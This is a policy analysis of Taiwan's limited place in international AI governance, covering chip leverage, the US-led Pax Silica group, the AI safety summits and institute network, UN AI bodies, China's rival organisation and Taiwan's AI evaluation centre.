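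Chips have helped Taiwan more with unofficial ties. Ministers and officials from countries that do not recognise Taiwan come to its trade shows, and Washington negotiated a long agreement with Taiwan's representative office, which it does not recognise as an embassy. These contacts deal mainly with investment and supply. At SEMICON, the Americans and Europeans were asking Taiwanese companies to build factories abroad. According to Reuters, neither was offering Taiwan a place in an international body.

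The dependence can also work against Taiwan. A commentary from the Australian think tank Lowy Institute warns that Taiwan's dominance in chips could provoke higher tariffs and demands for costly concessions, and points to President Trump's reported interest in having the US government invest in Intel, TSMC's American rival. It also expresses hope that Taiwan can build an "AI shield" by making itself indispensable to AI infrastructure and governance as well. The warning has held up better, since in the February agreement Taiwan made long lists of promises to get roughly the same tariff as its neighbours.

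### New fabs abroad and the cost of a threat

In their 2024 study, Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association projected that Taiwan's share of advanced logic capacity would fall from 69 per cent in 2022 to 47 per cent by 2032, while the US share would rise from almost nothing to 28 per cent. At that time, TSMC planned to spend US$65 billion in Arizona. It is now investing US$265 billion there, according to AsiaOne.

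American officials want more of Taiwan's chip industry to move to the United States. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in January 2026 that the aim was to bring over 40 per cent of the supply chain, which Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called impossible. In September Lutnick repeated that companies not making chips in the United States would face tariffs. Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the Taiwanese packaging company ASE, told the SEMICON audience that he did not think the industry had "a choice not to do that".

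Taiwan still has some time to use its leverage, because fabs take years to build and TSMC has so far started its newest processes at home. Liu writes that senior science officials in Taiwan want the most advanced research to stay there because critics fear that moving too much abroad would weaken the silicon shield. But Washington can count and inspect every AI chip made in Arizona under its own law. Taiwan's consent to an AI agreement is therefore probably worth more now than it will be in ten years.

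A threat to withhold chips would speed up customers' move away from Taiwan. Japan made a similar threat in 2019, when it tightened controls on three chip-making materials for South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean companies found other suppliers and developed some substitutes. The controls did not shut down any major fab, and Japan lifted them in 2023. TSMC's customers could not replace it as quickly, but they would have a far stronger reason to try, and their governments would help pay.

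Withholding exports can work for some countries. China's restrictions on rare-earth exports in 2025 helped bring the United States to a trade truce. But Taiwan, unlike China, depends on the United States for its defence and has for years presented itself as a supplier that will always deliver. Its case for a place in international bodies rests partly on that record. If it stopped shipments to get a seat in one of these bodies, other governments would have good reason to doubt that it would keep sharing data or admitting inspectors in the next dispute.

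## Pax Silica: taking part without signing

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that want AI chips, and the minerals, energy and machines needed to make them, to come from countries they trust. The US State Department launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025 with a short declaration. Taiwan attended the launch and the group's second summit in June 2026, but did not sign the declaration at either. Instead, the unofficial offices that represent Taiwan and the United States to each other signed a separate statement endorsing the declaration's principles.

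### What signatories promise

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is little more than a page long and uses noncommittal verbs. Signatories "encourage" joint work on every layer of the AI supply chain, from refining minerals to making chips and building frontier models. They "intend" to cooperate more on economic and national security, and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also "understand the importance" of working together to enforce their own rules on sensitive technology, which is the closest the text comes to export controls. The passages on dumping and overcapacity are plainly about China, though the declaration doesn't name it.

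Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the declaration "non-binding" two days after the launch. The text creates no secretariat or budget, sets no conditions for joining or leaving, and appoints nobody to judge whether a signatory has kept its commitments.

A government therefore gives up very little by signing, which probably helps explain how fast the group grew. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts seven signatories at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Other accounts differ by a country or two because some governments came to the launch but signed later. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten more joined around the June summit, bringing the total to 24. The ten included Germany, the EU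 and the Netherlands, where ASML is based. By August there were 25 signatories.

### Taiwan's separate statement

At the launch, the organisers listed Taiwan as a "guest contributor", along with the EU, Canada and the OECD. In *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*, Chen, Wu and Gorin report that their broadcaster, TaiwanPlus, asked why Taiwan, the world's main supplier of AI chips, was not a full member. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, answered that it might add members in early 2026.

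One possible explanation is that two founding members asked for Taiwan's part to be limited. Heidlage and Kolluru told their consultancy's clients this in *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, but they named neither the two governments nor their sources, so the claim is only a plausible rumour.

On 27 January 2026 AIT and TECRO signed a joint statement at the sixth Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue, a series of talks between American and Taiwanese officials that began in 2020. Helberg and Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, watched but did not sign. Focus Taiwan quotes the central passage, in which the two sides "endorse the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration" and agree to deepen economic cooperation "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories". BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security* summarises the rest.

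| | Declaration, December 2025 | Joint statement, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Governments, and the European Commission for the EU | AIT and TECRO |
| Subjects | The whole AI supply chain, from minerals to frontier models | AI and chip supply chains, drone parts, economic coercion, projects in third countries, tax barriers to investment |
| Taiwan's counterpart | None | The United States |
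| Can other governments join? | Yes, and they have | No, it is bilateral |

The bilateral text is in one respect more useful than the declaration, because it deals with matters Taiwan cares about. The Taipei Times reported that the same dialogue covered the protection of undersea cables, satellite links in case China cuts the cables, and double taxation, a long-standing complaint of Taiwanese investors. President Lai Ching-te said afterwards that the two sides were setting up working groups. Signing the declaration would not by itself have brought any of this.

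Taiwan also took part in the June summit, represented by its deputy digital minister, Hou Yi-hsiu. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) describes it as a "non-signatory participant". None of the 24 signatories recognises Taiwan, and three of them, Costa Rica, Panama and El Salvador, have switched recognition from Taipei to Beijing since 2007. Taiwan's foreign ministry said such cooperation would help widen Taiwan's international space, CNA reported.

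The other members have promised Taiwan nothing, though Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have promised, however loosely, to cooperate with each other. Taiwan also has no say in who joins or what the group does next, and it attends summits only if Washington invites it.

How much Taiwan loses by not signing will depend on whether the group does anything important. On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, and proposed five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Taiwan was not among the ten, but neither were Germany, the Netherlands or the EU, so its diplomatic status alone can't explain its absence. If the working groups start deciding how members certify or track chips, Taiwan will have to follow decisions it did not help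 to make, as it already does in aviation.

### Why the obstacle is political

The declaration does not require signatories to be states. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the Commission had signed on behalf of the EU, which is not a state. The declaration refers to "our respective economies", much as APEC does, but also to "our nations".

Taiwan has also signed a similar declaration before. In April 2022 Audrey Tang, who later became its digital minister, signed the American-led Declaration for the Future of the Internet at an online ceremony hosted by the White House. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Commission signed too, the Taipei Times reported. It too was a non-binding statement of principles, so signing beside Taiwan did not commit anyone to a view of its status.

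The reason for the change is unclear. Beijing is more sensitive about chips than about internet freedom, and each country has more influence in a group of seven founders than in one of about 60. The Trump administration was also trying to keep a trade truce with China, and announced in the same week as the launch that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips there. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) notes that American officials have hinted Taiwan may sign in future. They could allow this without changing the text.

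### The June statement on AI opportunity

At the June summit, 35 signatories, including the United States, adopted a second document, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Taiwan probably did not sign it. CNA's *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026) reports that Taiwan attended and that more than 30 countries signed, but does not say that Taiwan was one of them. CNA is Taiwan's own news agency and would very likely have reported a Taiwanese signature.

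The numbers also fit, since Tanner and colleagues count more than 12 "affiliate" countries at the summit besides the 24 signatories of the declaration, so some of those present cannot have signed. However, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) lists the signers as 35 "countries and regions". Japanese officials often use that phrase to include Taiwan, but it would also cover the EU. The State Department's list of signatories would settle whether Taiwan signed. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported the list's publication on 26 June.

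Taiwan would have had no trouble agreeing to the contents of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signers favour a "pro-growth regulatory environment", joint research on energy and chips, and easier flows of venture capital, and they want to export their AI technology together.

### Certifying shipments, starting in Panama

The group's most concrete project is Pax Pass, a planned platform for showing where a shipment of chips, AI hardware or critical minerals came from and whether its papers are in order. A shipper would attach a cryptographic credential to the cargo. The platform would compare that credential with manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and software would score the shipment's risk. National customs services would still make the decisions, but they could clear trusted cargo quickly and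 spend their time on the rest.

The first phase is a pilot with Panama's ports and customs. If it works, a second phase would extend the platform to other economies. The State Department offered up to US$50 million and took applications until 20 August 2026, but the public listing showed total programme funding of $0. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not verify that anyone had won an award or started work.

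Taiwan's chip exporters would probably make little use of the pilot. A pallet of AI processors is worth millions of dollars and weighs little, so it normally travels by air, and even finished servers often do. The Panama Canal matters more for bulky goods shipped from Asia to the American east coast. It is also unclear who is eligible. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), Helberg described the service as one for "Pax partners", but he did not say whether that includes participants that have not signed.

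Taiwan may be able to take part in the second phase of Pax Silica without signing. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that the plans for that phase include Indonesia, which has not joined the group. A version that began at Taiwan's main airport would be far more valuable than one in Panama.

Bean suggests that live tracking data could help to enforce export controls on AI chips, and it might, within limits. A credential can show that a crate left a real factory and reached the address on its papers, but not whether somebody then forwarded it to China, which is how server smugglers usually work. Smugglers can also avoid Pax Pass, since it is a fast lane for those who apply. It would help most if nearly all honest exporters used it, because the remaining shipments would then stand out.

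### Whether the group does any safety work

Pax Silica has so far done no AI safety governance in the sense of testing models, sharing incident reports or limiting training. One line of the founding declaration describes "trustworthy systems" as essential to security and prosperity, but the declaration makes no commitment based on it. In the June statement, signers want companies to be free to "test, deploy, and scale" secure AI, but no government undertakes to check the test results.

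Helberg told the June summit that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". When asked about the dangers of AI, he said his government saw them in practical terms, as threats to critical infrastructure and cyber security.

His government had just acted on that view alone. That same month, The National reported, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered citizens of every other Pax Silica member, though those members had signed up to an "endeavor" to share the full range of AI technology. Helberg said Washington was releasing its most advanced models carefully to keep friends and partners from coming under attack. The order was the closest any member came to a frontier safety measure around the time of the summit, and the group had no part in it.

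Pax Silica could still matter to AI safety because its meetings regularly bring together officials from every government that would have to help count AI chips outside China, although they meet to discuss other subjects. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have signed, and Taiwan takes part without signing.

### Earlier arrangements of the same kind

The United States has attached Taiwan to its initiatives in this way before. In October 2016 it and dozens of other governments issued a declaration on the export and use of armed drones. Taiwan did not join the declaration but published its own statement of support. In *AIT Welcomes Taiwan's Statement of Support for Joint Declaration*, the American Institute in Taiwan praised the move and pointed out that Taiwan is a hub for goods in transit across the region, so its export controls matter to those of other countries. Taiwan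 can issue such an endorsement without anyone's consent, but doing so gives it no claim on the governments that signed the original.

The January statement goes further than that, since an American office signed it too. Its closest model is the *Joint Declaration on 5G Security* (2020), which the American Institute in Taiwan and TECRO issued "on behalf of their respective authorities" while Washington was agreeing similar texts with European governments one by one.

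AIT and TECRO's workshop programme, the Global Cooperation and Training Framework, shows how a bilateral arrangement can take in more countries. Japan became a full partner in 2019, Australia in 2021 and Canada in 2024, according to the Australian Office's *Joint Statement on the 10th Anniversary* (2025). Each joined through its own unofficial office in Taipei, with no vote that Beijing could influence. Other hosts have been able to run events under the framework's name since 2021, and by the anniversary they had held 24 in 17 countries. The partners now want "additional formal cooperation mechanisms", which suggests that they too see the limits of workshops. The framework could teach officials from many countries how to test an AI model, but it has no means of exchanging confidential test results or holding participants to their commitments.

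In 2022 the United States proposed "Chip 4", regular talks on chip supply with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Apart from the Netherlands, these four are the most important places in the industry. Senior officials held a video meeting in February 2023, but little followed. A commentary in Taiwan News blames political tensions among the members and pressure from China. South Korea had particular reason to hesitate, because Samsung and SK Hynix both run large memory fabs in China.

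Three years later Japan and South Korea signed the Pax Silica declaration at once. The new group was larger and its subject broader, so no member stood out as much. But Taiwan no longer took part as one of four equals. If Heidlage and Kolluru's sources are right, the others signed partly because Taiwan was kept in a lesser role.

The Taiwan News commentary concludes instead that Chip 4 was too ambitious. It proposes a yearly working-level dialogue on AI governance among Taipei, Tokyo and Seoul through their existing semi-official channels, with technical groups on common standards for advanced models and on reporting serious incidents. Unlike Pax Silica, this would be safety work, and it would not need an American host. However, it would depend on South Korea, whose caution was a large part of the problem with Chip 4.

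### One patron, and no China

CEPA, a think tank in Washington, finds Pax Silica's criteria for taking part unclear and its commitments vague. It also doubts that an "America First" government can build an alliance that benefits everyone. Bean, who supports the initiative, lists similar complaints and adds that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He describes it as a hub with spoke-like bilateral agreements, and Taiwan's January statement is one of the spokes.

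Dependence on the hub is a serious risk for Taiwan. Washington could end Taiwan's participation by not inviting it, perhaps as a concession in trade talks with China, just as Beijing could end Taiwan's participation in the World Health Organization by withdrawing its consent. Taiwan would have nobody to appeal to. The initiative is also closely tied to one official and one administration, and the Stimson Center points out that the same administration has withdrawn the United States from 66 international organisations. Funding is uncertain too. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put US$250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times found no record of how much of that had been approved by Congress or spent.

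Still, American support can outlast a change of president. The training framework began under President Obama and has continued under Trump, Biden and Trump again. It may have lasted because it was cheap and uncontroversial, but its other partners also gave it some support outside Washington. Taiwan could seek similar backing by asking Japan, the Netherlands or the EU for statements like the January one. Each would be as weak as the first, but a change in White House policy would not end them all at once.

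China's absence is harder to judge, because excluding China is partly the group's purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reads the group as a way to spread American AI technology and contain Chinese technology. The exclusion also makes it much easier for Taiwan to take part, since Beijing can't object as a member. But it has a drawback even for supply chains, because Chinese companies supply nearly all the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. The Stimson Center notes that China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024.

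The drawbacks would be greater for AI safety. Members could agree among themselves to count the chips that leave Taiwan, which would cover most of the world's supply. But the count would miss Huawei chips made in China, and it would not show what Chinese developers were training. An agreement to limit frontier training would need China's signature, and China is unlikely to sign one with a club founded to compete with it.

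## AI summits, safety institutes and UN talks

Since 2023 governments have done most of their joint work on AI safety at a series of summits, in a network of testing institutes that grew out of the summits and, more recently, at the UN. Unlike Pax Silica, these forums deal with the risks of AI models, and several include China. Taiwan's government has no formal place in any of them.

The AI summits are the easiest for Taiwan to enter. They have no members, charter or permanent staff, and the host draws up the guest list, so any willing host could have invited Taiwan.

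### Four guest lists

| Summit | Host | China's part | Taiwan's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | Government, companies and researchers | Nobody on the official list |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Government at the ministerial meeting only | Nobody on the official list |
| Paris, February 2025 | France | Government; signed the closing statement | Audrey Tang, in an unclear capacity; a deputy minister on the programme of a side event |
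| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Vice-minister spoke in the plenary; endorsed the declaration | Four experts, as panellists |

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 27 foreign governments and dozens of companies and research institutes as participants at Bletchley. The list includes the chip companies Nvidia, Arm, Graphcore and Samsung, but not TSMC. Britain could have invited TSMC without taking a position on Taiwan's status. Perhaps the organisers saw no link between a contract manufacturer and the safety of models. It is also unclear whether anyone in Taiwan asked to attend.

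The Seoul summit's hosts reused the Bletchley invitation list, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only 20 governments, including the two hosts, so some invitees apparently did not attend. The document lists no Taiwanese participant of any kind.

That November, Lord Alton, a member of the House of Lords, asked whether Britain would support Taiwan's participation in future summits. The Foreign Office minister Baroness Chapman replied on 12 December 2024 that attendance was a matter for each host country, according to the text Alton published on his website. Hosts do decide who attends, but Britain did not apply its own policy of supporting Taiwan as a guest when it hosted the 2023 summit or co-hosted the 2024 one.

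Paris is the hardest case to classify. Audrey Tang had stepped down as Taiwan's digital minister in May 2024 and become an ambassador-at-large for cyber affairs. Tang describes attending the summit in a talk transcribed on SayIt, an archive of Taiwanese officials' speeches and meetings. Elsewhere, Tang explains such trips as being "summoned by missions of Taiwan around the world". Tang also helped to launch a project in Paris that develops free online-safety tools. None of this shows whether France invited Tang as an official, as an expert or as part of that project.

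The events that publicly listed a Taiwanese speaker took place at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, on the summit's second day. One was a session on AI and democracy, for which ENS-PSL's *Audrey Tang* lists Tang as "Taiwan Cyber Ambassador". A private American group organised another session that afternoon, with Taiwan's deputy digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, on the programme, according to the Boston Global Forum's *AI Action Summit Event* (2025).

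France's minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, met Taiwan's deputy science minister in Paris eleven weeks before the summit. According to a trip report by Taiwan's science council, they discussed energy-efficient computing and start-ups, and Chappaz mentioned that France was planning the summit, but the report records no invitation.

By Tang's count, 61 countries signed the closing statement, while Britain and the United States refused. Taiwan was not a signatory. The statement was written on behalf of "participants from over 100 countries", including companies, researchers and civil society, so its wording would not have prevented Taiwan from signing (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

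Taiwan was more visible in New Delhi a year later. Its representative in India said that four experts from Taiwan were serving as panellists, according to Asianet Newsable's *Taiwan-India AI partnership driven by semiconductor investments* (2026). Taiwan's news agency interviewed three of them for Focus Taiwan's *Taiwanese experts see model for 'sovereign AI' development in India* (2026). They were a law professor, the head of a training academy and Hsia Yun, a researcher at the government-funded National Institute of Cyber Security. Hsia hoped that Taiwan could "participate more deeply in discussions on AI governance".

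China sent a vice-minister of science, Chen Jiachang, to India's AI Impact Summit, where he presented Xi Jinping's plan for global AI governance to the plenary, according to I-AIIG (2026), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including China and the United States, adopted the non-binding declaration. Taiwan was almost certainly not one of them, since China is very unlikely to have endorsed a text that Taiwan also endorsed.

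The official lists for the first two summits included nobody from Taiwan, but Taiwanese experts attended the next two, in Paris and New Delhi, which were larger and covered more topics. Bletchley was a small meeting about the dangers of frontier models. In Paris, safety was one of five planned topics, and New Delhi was partly a trade fair. Taiwan's experts may have got in just because these later summits were larger, and governments had less to say about safety there.

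Switzerland plans to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The Swiss government can invite whom it likes, and it has recognised the People's Republic of China since 1950. It is not known to have invited Taiwan.

### What South Korea did two months earlier

In March 2024, two months before the AI summit in Seoul, South Korea hosted the third Summit for Democracy, a series that US President Joe Biden had started. Tang, then still digital minister, took part.

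South Korea made that participation as inconspicuous as possible. The Taipei Times reported that neither government announced it beforehand, and that the session's programme listed only a possible video message, in fine print at the end. Tang sent a recording instead of travelling to Seoul, and a South Korean announcer introduced it as the contribution of an expert "in a private capacity". In it, Tang said that Taiwan suffers more than its share of cyberattacks and was willing to work with others on safe AI.

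Even so, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China firmly opposed the invitation and told Seoul to stop giving Taiwanese independence forces a platform. South Korea had given Taiwan very little and still drew a complaint from its largest trading partner. South Korean officials probably remembered this in May, when they wanted a Chinese minister at the AI summit.

American hosts have been more willing to include Taiwan, within limits. In July 2021, a US government commission on AI and national security held a technology summit in Washington, where the American secretaries of state, defence and commerce spoke. Taiwan's representative, Hsiao Bi-khim, attended in person and Tang joined online, the Taipei Times reported. But at Biden's first democracy summit, also in 2021, US officials cut the video of Tang's talk after a slide showed a map with Taiwan and China in different colours.

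Unlike the hosts of those meetings, Britain wanted China to attend the first AI summit, at Bletchley, and accepted criticism at home for inviting it. A host that wants Beijing's cooperation on frontier AI has a reason not to invite Taiwan, even if Beijing never raises the issue. China and Taiwan both attend APEC meetings on AI, but Taiwan joined APEC on agreed terms in 1991. The AI summits have no such terms, so every host would have to negotiate them afresh.

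### The institute network and the safety report

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their AI safety institutes in a network. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

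Neither Taiwan nor China was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes. The network has no treaty and no link to the UN, so Resolution 2758 does not apply to it, and China has no vote. Formally, Taiwan would need only the agreement of the existing members to join, though one reluctant government could probably block it. The name of Taiwan's delegation would still be a problem, but the members could choose "Chinese Taipei" or one of several other names.

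The network is also where absence could do the most harm, because members do technical work together. Their institutes run joint tests, in which several teams put the same questions to the same model and compare scores. They do this because small differences in method, such as how many tries a model gets or who judges the answers, can change a result considerably. Members publish much of what they learn, but outsiders don't hear about failed attempts and lack the informal contacts through which teams warn each other of problems.

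The International AI Safety Report also began at Bletchley. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which summarises the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 30 governments, including China's, have nominated members of its advisory panel, as have the EU, the OECD and the UN, but Taiwan has no nominee.

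Taiwan loses little by having no nominee. The report is free to read, sets no rules, and is written mostly by researchers whom the chair invites as individuals. A Taiwanese scientist could write part of a chapter without any government having to take a position on Taiwan's status. A nominee could comment on drafts on Taiwan's behalf, which might matter for passages on chips or cyberattacks but would be unlikely to change the conclusions.

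### From invitations to UN membership

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it. The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and a second is due in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues call the Geneva meeting the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part.

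Taiwan cannot join UN talks on AI that are limited to member states. It could lobby the French or Indian government for an invitation to an AI summit, but it has no equivalent host to lobby at the UN, because the secretariat treats it as a province of China and most members endorse Beijing's one-China principle. Its diplomatic allies can raise its absence during debates, as they do at the World Health Assembly.

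Companies, academics and civil society groups took part in the dialogue alongside governments, and India's news agency, in *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue* (2026), describes it as a "universal, multi-stakeholder UN forum". The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. A Taiwanese university or charity could send one, but attending in person may be harder, since UN offices in Geneva and New York have repeatedly turned away visitors whose only identity documents were Taiwanese.

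The Secretary-General picked the panel's 40 members from nearly 2,700 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them. They serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives, which in theory suits Taiwan well. But no more than two members may have the same nationality. If the UN followed its usual practice of treating Taiwan as part of China, a Taiwanese applicant would have to compete with the mainland's best-known AI scientists for the same two places, and would then need the approval of the General Assembly, where many member states support Beijing.

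If AI governance talks moved from summits to the UN, Taiwan would go from being mostly excluded by hosts to being excluded entirely. It would lose little at first. Participants at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised found the Geneva talks abstract, and noted that the dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. Taiwan would lose much more if governments later gave a UN body practical tasks, such as collecting incident reports or keeping a register of large computing sites. It would then need a special arrangement like the one for nuclear inspections, which began while Taiwan was still a member of the agency responsible for them.

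Some meetings are still held by invitation. France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to the June 2026 G7 summit as partner countries. It also seated the heads of AI companies with the leaders, and the talks covered supply-chain security and sharing incident reports. China does not belong to the G7, and all seven members have called for Taiwan's participation in international organisations. A future host could invite the head of TSMC as easily as France invited the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

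### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is building an intergovernmental body of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at the APEC leaders' meeting that autumn. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026 in Shanghai, which is also its likely headquarters. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation.

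Taiwan will almost certainly be unable to join this body except as part of a Chinese delegation, which no government in Taipei would accept. Taiwan cannot rely on the bargaining that helped it join APEC and get in line for GATT membership, because China founded this body and other governments want something from China.

How much this matters depends on what the organisation does. If it mostly offers training, cheap computing and Chinese models to developing countries, Taiwan will lose some influence and perhaps some customers. It would matter more if Beijing insisted on holding talks about limits on frontier AI there, which would make the United States a guest in a Chinese forum. Beijing would then claim to speak for Taiwan, even though it cannot make a Taiwanese fab open its records to anyone.

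Washington is unlikely to accept such a venue. The organisation is more likely to give Beijing another group of governments used to discussing AI without Taiwan. If its members bring common positions to the UN dialogue in 2027, they could make the UN even less accommodating.

### What Taiwan can test

Taiwan's claim to be a useful partner rests partly on its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 14 January 2026. According to Tseng's *Taiwan's strategic leap into AI*, the act defines AI much as the EU's AI Act does and sets out seven principles, including safety, transparency, privacy and accountability. It makes the National Science and Technology Council the main regulator and leaves much of the practical work, including risk assessment, to the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

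The act is mostly a framework for later rules. Its principles would be familiar to EU or Japanese officials, which makes cooperation easier. But the principles alone do not require anyone to test a frontier model before release or to report an accident, and Taiwan has no frontier developers.

The AI Evaluation Center, which the digital ministry set up in 2023, is the nearest thing Taiwan has to an AI safety institute. By August 2026 it had assessed 163 large language models, according to Taiwan News. It tests them on comprehension of the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan, knowledge of Taiwanese society, and agreement with Taiwan's values. The digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, said the results help users understand the models' capabilities and risks. The centre also plans to evaluate specialised models for fields such as law and finance.

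None of the three criteria measures dangerous capabilities, meaning whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or could itself escape human control. According to a meeting transcript on SayIt, the centre's plans extend to models that recognise objects, classify sounds or generate images, but not to dangerous capabilities.

The American and British institutes are best known for those tests, which are hard to run from outside. They require specialists in biology and hacking, secure premises and, ideally, access to a model before its release. The American institute, CAISI, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Taiwan's centre is not known to have any such agreements. An American government order in June 2026 cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, which suggests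 that even a very good Taiwanese laboratory would depend on American permission.

Some of the centre's work would still be useful abroad. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, because developers do most of their safety training in English. Members of the institute network have run a joint exercise in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Taiwan could add traditional Chinese, Hakka, Taiwanese Hokkien and several Indigenous languages, for which few other governments have testers.

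The score for Taiwan's values is less suited to international work. It presumably helps identify Chinese models that repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan, which is reasonable for a Taiwanese ministry to check. But other institutes would have little use for the result, and a joint report that included it would certainly annoy Beijing.

Cyber security is probably the area where Taiwan can contribute most. The island's networks are under constant attack, its specialists have a lot of recent experience, and hacking is among the dangerous capabilities that have advanced fastest in AI models. Most of that experience is at the National Institute of Cyber Security rather than the evaluation centre. Combining the two would be a reasonable way to create something like the British or American safety institute, if the government wanted one.

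### Routes that are open now

Joint testing could begin with one partner. Taiwan's centre and Japan's AI safety institute, for example, could run the same tests on an openly available model and compare results, under a letter between the two countries' unofficial offices. No third government would have to agree. Taiwan already has relevant contacts. The Japanese AI governance scholar Arisa Ema visited the digital ministry in January 2026, and that September Lin met American officials and technology companies in Washington, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026). The partner could later propose Taiwan to the network if it found the work useful, or end the exchange without having to explain why if it lost interest.

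Standards bodies differ in how open they are to Taiwan. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) admits one national body per country, and China's holds that place. The International Telecommunication Union, which is working on benchmarks for AI models, is a UN agency. The engineers' association IEEE, which also writes AI standards, accepts individuals and companies from anywhere, and many Taiwanese belong to it. Taiwan's accreditation body is also part of an international arrangement whose members accept test reports from each other's approved laboratories. This offers a practical opening, because the evaluation centre wants to help private companies set up AI testing laboratories and to match its own procedures to international certification. Foreign buyers might one day accept those laboratories' reports without a new diplomatic agreement.

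Taiwanese experts can also take part in a personal capacity, as they did in New Delhi. They need only an invitation from the organiser and perhaps their employer's permission. This arrangement worked poorly at the WHO, where Beijing vetted the names of Taiwanese specialists who attended as individuals. The AI summits and the safety report have no known vetting of this kind. Experts who take part this way can share knowledge and hear others' concerns, but they cannot make commitments on Taiwan's behalf.

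Companies can make their own commitments. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reports that AI companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East agreed to safety commitments at the summit. They promised to publish how they would measure severe risks and at what point they would stop developing a model. The group included Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but no Taiwanese company. The commitments hardly fit Taiwan's industry, because the language models released by companies such as Foxconn and MediaTek are far less capable than the leading ones. A version for manufacturers would suit it better. TSMC or Foxconn could promise to check who ends up with their AI chips and servers, but nobody has yet drafted such a commitment.

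Taiwan can also take part by hosting international meetings. RightsCon, a large conference on technology and human rights, met in Taipei in February 2025, two weeks after the Paris summit, with 3,217 participants from 155 countries. *RightsCon 2025 Successfully Concludes in Taipei* (2025), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, credits the event with helping Taiwan overcome "long-standing barriers" to global discussions on AI. This overstates the effect, because the barriers were still there a year later in New Delhi. But the ministry also reports that its delegates discussed the Paris summit with the French government at RightsCon and joined four closed-door meetings on AI and cyber security.

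### Whether Taiwan is already a rule-taker

Chiang Tai-chin, who directs the Japan Center at a Taiwanese economic research institute, argues in the Taipei Times that Taiwan is a "rules taker" in AI. He points to the UN panel, where the Japanese professor Yutaka Matsuo has a seat and Taiwan has none. He thinks Japan can promote its industry's interests while the rules are still forming. The panel's risk classifications could then become a trade barrier, raising costs for Taiwanese software companies and shutting out those that cannot meet the new standards.

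This overstates what the panel does. When it presented its first report in July, its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Matsuo is one of its 40 members and serves as an individual. The summit declarations are not binding, so they have imposed no rules on Taiwan.

The AI rules that constrain Taiwanese companies come mostly from the EU and the United States. For example, a Taiwanese company that sells an AI medical device in the EU must follow the EU's AI Act. Taiwan had no part in writing the Act, but neither had Japan or South Korea. Full diplomatic recognition would not change Taiwan's position, because it is a mid-sized economy that sells to larger ones.

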